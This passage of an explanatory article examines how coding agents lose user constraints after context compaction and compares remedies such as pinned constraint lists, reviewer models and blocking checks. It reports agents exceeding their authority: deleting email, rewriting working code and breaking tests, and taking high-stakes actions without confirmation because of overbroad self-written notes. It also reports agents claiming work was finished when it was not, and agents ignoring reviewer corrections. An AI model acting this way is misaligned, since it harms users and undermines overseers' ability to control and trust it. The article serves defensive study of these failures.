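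If the agent writes that message, it is another summary and may omit the timeout, so the user should check it before starting again. Frequent restarts are also inconvenient. Gamage suggests ending or resetting sessions once they reach a token limit, which would be about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. A coding agent can use that many by reading a few files.

### How a pinned constraint works

A pinned constraint doesn't depend on anyone remembering to repeat it. The application handles it in four steps:

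1. After each user message, it looks for instructions that should outlast the current request.
2. It saves them in a list outside the conversation, so compaction can't shorten or reword them.
3. After each compaction, it adds the list to the new context unchanged.
4. When the user changes or withdraws an instruction, it updates the list.

*Lost in Context Compaction* tests the first three steps. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and extracts any lasting constraints. It also receives the assistant's previous reply, to interpret requests such as "do that going forward", and the existing list of constraints, to avoid duplicates. For each constraint, it records a one-sentence version and a short quotation from the user. After compaction, the application places the list after the summary.

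The results in the table are percentages averaged over six compaction methods. The two-choice questions that measure compliance are the same as in the main test.

| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept by compaction alone | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Constraints kept by the extractor | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.3 |
| Compliance, constraint never given | 46.1 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| Compliance after compaction alone | 54.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
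| Compliance with the extracted list added | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| Compliance with the original constraint added | 98.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

Adding the extracted list worked almost as well as adding the original constraint. The extractor was least reliable for constraints on what an agent may do, such as sending email, but kept 88 percent of them.

These results probably overstate how well an extractor would work in ordinary use. Every constraint in this test began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it easy to recognise as lasting. The researchers also don't report how often the extractor saved something the user had meant for one task only. They measured compliance on the next reply, when the list came immediately before the question. In the inbox test, where agents worked for many rounds after a reminder, 13 percent of sessions still ended in deletions.

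A timeout could be harder to extract than most of the constraints tested. The extractor's prompt excludes uncertain cases and instructions that concern only the current task. "Set a 47-second timeout on every request to this server" is part of the current task, but it also applies to files the agent will write hours later, so an extractor could reasonably classify it either way.

The fourth step is missing from this system, which only adds entries. If the user later changes the timeout to 60 seconds, the list could contain both 47 and 60, and the model would have to work out which applies. A safer design would store each instruction as a record with separate fields:

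| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | Request timeout |
| Applies to | All requests to this supplier's server |
| Value | 47 seconds |
| User's words | The original sentence, including the reason |
| Status | Active since the first message |

When the user asks for 60, the application can mark the old record as replaced and add a new one. If the user asks for 30 on the health check only, the application adds a narrower record and keeps 47 for everything else. A person or a model still has to recognise that the new message changes an existing record, and a model can make mistakes in doing so.

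Users can also pin values by hand in a project's instruction file. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads one called AGENTS.md. Compaction can't change a file on disk, but the file protects the 47 in a long session only if the application sends the file to the model again after compaction.

### Records that are out of date

Agents still treat a pinned value as authoritative after it stops being correct. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with `print` although the code had moved to a logging library. Each project required four or five such choices. Each convention was the outdated one about half the time,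 so a model's own preference could not explain the overall result.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working modules to fit the outdated file, which broke the project's tests in 17 cases.

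Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The application presents the instruction file as instructions, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, an outdated line in the instruction file also takes priority over the code it once described.

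Outdated files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 74 percent of the AI configuration files had not changed since they were added.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code rather than the documentation where the two disagree and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4 to 91 percent. No agent rewrote existing code in these runs, and all the tests passed.

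The same sentence could cause an override in the timeout example. Suppose the user adds the timeout of 47 to the project's file while five older modules still contain 30. An agent that gives the code precedence would write 30 in a sixth module. Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file was out of date, so their rule is safe only when the code is more likely to be right. The version history usually shows whether the file or the code changed last, and an agent could check it or ask the user.

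### Notes that are too broad

A note can also be wrong from the start if the model generalizes the instruction when writing it down. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that models write for use in later sessions. A user asked for a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model finished the chore and wrote a note.

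In a new session, the model then received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details. It should have asked the user or run an available check before acting, and the researchers counted how often it did neither.

Across five Claude models, a judge model rated 93 percent of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. One note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1 percent of runs without notes, but with notes the rate rose to 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 percent for Opus, depending on the type of task. The stronger Fable 5 was much less affected, acting unsafely in about 5 percent of runs on tasks where it could ask the user.

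Keeping a transcript of the first session instead of the model's own notes reduced unsafe actions but didn't eliminate them. On tasks where Sonnet 4.6 could ask the user, the rate fell from about 80 percent to about a third. Reviewing the notes might not help much, because notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest.

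Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure, and agents may overextend a permission more readily than a number. But they can overextend a timeout too. A note such as "the user prefers 47-second timeouts" leaves out which supplier the timeout was for, so an agent that reads it may set 47 seconds for every other service. This is a reason to store where a value applies and to put the user's own words back into the context along with any shorter version.

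### Having a model review the work

Reminders and pinned constraints act before the agent writes anything, whereas a reviewer checks what it wrote. The simplest form of review is to ask the agent to check its own work before finishing.

A model checking its own work may have the same prior that caused the mistake. If it rereads the new file without the user's message, a 30-second timeout looks as normal as it did when the model wrote it. Asking the model again may not help, since DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated its wrong answers in Wu and Xiao's experiment.

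A reviewer that runs on a different model may also share the prior. In that experiment, the overlap between DeepSeek's errors and GPT-6-astra's was 78 percent. If a reviewer overlooked that share of an agent's wrong timeouts, it would catch only about one in five.

The reviewer's task is much easier if the reviewer receives both the stored record and the new file, because it can then compare the 30 in the file with the 47 in the record instead of judging whether 30 looks reasonable. A direct test of self-checking would compare three reviewers on the same set of overrides: the agent without the record, the agent with it, and a different model with it.

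An agent's decision that it has finished is also weak evidence that its work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted its work in every run, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them.

Meta's Wink system uses a separate model to review agents while they work. Every few steps, the reviewer checks the session so far for problems such as ignored instructions, loops and failed tool calls. If it finds one, the application inserts a correction into the agent's context, where the user doesn't see it. The agent keeps working during the review, so a correction can arrive several steps late.

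Nanda and colleagues had a judge model read up to 15 steps after a correction and decide whether the agent had recovered. For departures from the user's request, the recovery rate was 88 percent in sessions with one correction and 79 percent in sessions with several. These figures have no comparison group, and some agents would have recovered without help. Some had already recovered before the correction arrived.

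The comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. In one, the reviewer flagged a problem in 18.6 percent of its checks when it only observed and in 15.1 percent when it also sent corrections. In another, a 15-day test on half of the live traffic, engineers stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session. Both measures include loops and tool errors, so neither shows how many of the values users stated the system kept from being replaced.

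In a sample of sessions where the agent did not recover, the most common reason was that it had ignored the correction (37 percent). An agent can therefore ignore a reviewer that can only advise, just as it can ignore a reminder. The reviewer also has to notice the conflict, which in the timeout example means connecting a 30 in a new file with a message from two hours earlier.

### A check that blocks 30

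A program can enforce the value without relying on a model to notice it. Suppose the application has stored the record above, and the agent is about to save its second file:

1. The agent calls the tool that saves files, with code that sends a request to the supplier with a timeout of 30.
2. Before running the call, the application passes the code to a checking program.
3. The program finds every request to the supplier's server and reads its timeout.
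4. It compares 30 with the stored 47, rejects the call and returns a message: "Requests to this supplier must use a 47-second timeout. Line 18 uses 30."
5. The agent changes the line and calls the tool again. The values now match, and the application saves the file.

The model's prior has not changed, but the correct value is now in the most recent message. If the agent writes 30 again, the program rejects it again. The program that blocked stale library versions in the YUL study worked similarly, and for GitHub Actions both agents nearly always switched to the latest release.

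How much this helps depends on how many of the wrong values the program finds. In the earlier calculation, an agent that writes 47 with a probability of 0.98 gets 40 uses in a row right about 45 percent of the time. If the program catches nine in ten of the errors and the agent fixes each one, this rises to 92 percent. If the odds of writing 47 have dropped to 2.5 to 1, the same program raises the chance of 40 correct uses from one in 700,000 to only about 31 percent, because the agent makes many more errors and the program still misses one in ten.

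The program can miss a wrong timeout in several ways. The code may read the timeout from a settings file, or the library may expect it in milliseconds, as 47,000. The agent may leave out the timeout, so that the library's default applies. A wrong overall deadline for three attempts, such as the 90 seconds discussed earlier, doesn't contain the number 30. The program can also wrongly reject a test that deliberately uses a one-second timeout to imitate a slow server.

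The check must also be able to stop the call. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, which prevents the action. If the check only logged a warning, the 30 would still end up in the file.

### Turning instruction files into checks

Writing a separate program by hand for every instruction would take too long, so *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) has models write them. The system first splits a project's instruction file into individual rules. It keeps the headings above each rule so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" isn't applied to the whole project. A model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence, and a coding agent then turns most of the rules into short programs.

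Some of these programs inspect a command and its arguments before it runs and can block it. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or check which parts of the project depend on each other. For rules that require judgment, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning. The programs could therefore block a command with the wrong timeout before it runs, but they would normally catch a wrong timeout in a source file after the agent had written it.

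Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent had the instruction file in its context in all three conditions. It received no feedback in the first, criticism of its changes from a different model (Claude Opus 4.5) in the second, and the results of the checks in the third. Feedback could continue for up to five rounds.

| | File only | Model critic | ContextCov |
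|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time spent on feedback | None | 134 s | 28 s |
| Average total time | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

In a third of the tasks, the agent broke at least one rule that was in its context. The checks reduced this to about one in nine tasks without making the agent worse at fixing bugs. All the remaining violations were in the code itself, not in commands or the project's structure.

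The first row favours ContextCov because Sharma scored the changes with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. When the model critic scored them instead, it found no problems in 30 percent of ContextCov's changes and 29 percent of those made with the file alone. The checks clearly made the agent obey the rules as they were written into the checks, but they made almost no difference under the critic's different criteria.

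The 50.3 percent figure for the critic is also doubtful. Sharma reports the same results for that condition under both scoring methods: 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations. One set may be a copying error, so this result is weak evidence that criticism from a model makes compliance worse.

### Costs, false alarms and rules no program can check

The remedies that run in the background differ widely in cost, and their developers measured it in different ways:

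| Remedy | When it runs a model | Reported cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint extractor | At each user message | 0.03 to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens | Not reported |
| Wink | Every few steps | 5.3% fewer tokens per session | Detectors had to be right at least 80% of the time |
| ContextCov | Mostly when creating the checks | 28 seconds of feedback per task | About 17% of sampled warnings |

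The extractor needs little compute because it reads only the user's messages. It took longest on the chats, which averaged 257 user messages each. Wink's saving probably comes from agents wasting fewer steps, and it may not account for the tokens the reviewer uses.

ContextCov's false alarm rate comes from running its checks on existing code. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations, and people judged 83 percent of the 384 they reviewed to be real. False alarms could make up a larger share of warnings on new code if real violations are rarer there.

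Sharma chose to interpret unclear rules strictly. "Use pnpm", for example, blocks three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation. That seems right for a spending limit, but a false alarm about a timeout could lead the agent to change correct code, so the agent should be able to ask the user for an exception.

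Some rules can't be reduced to a comparison. The instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, for example, forbids changing a component by using another component's storage keys. A program can find the keys, but deciding which component they belong to and why the code uses them takes judgment. Of ContextCov's 788 checks, 93 (12 percent) relied on a model for this kind of judgment. The share may be higher for instructions that users give in conversation, because Sharma's test files drew on contribution guides and automated style settings, which contain many rules that a program can check.

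Other rules, such as "Don't act until I tell you to," sound like matters of judgment but are easy to enforce. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool ran without separate approval, so the agent's obedience was the only protection. An application could instead block each deletion until the user approves it on screen. The agent then couldn't delete anything without permission, even if compaction had removed the instruction.
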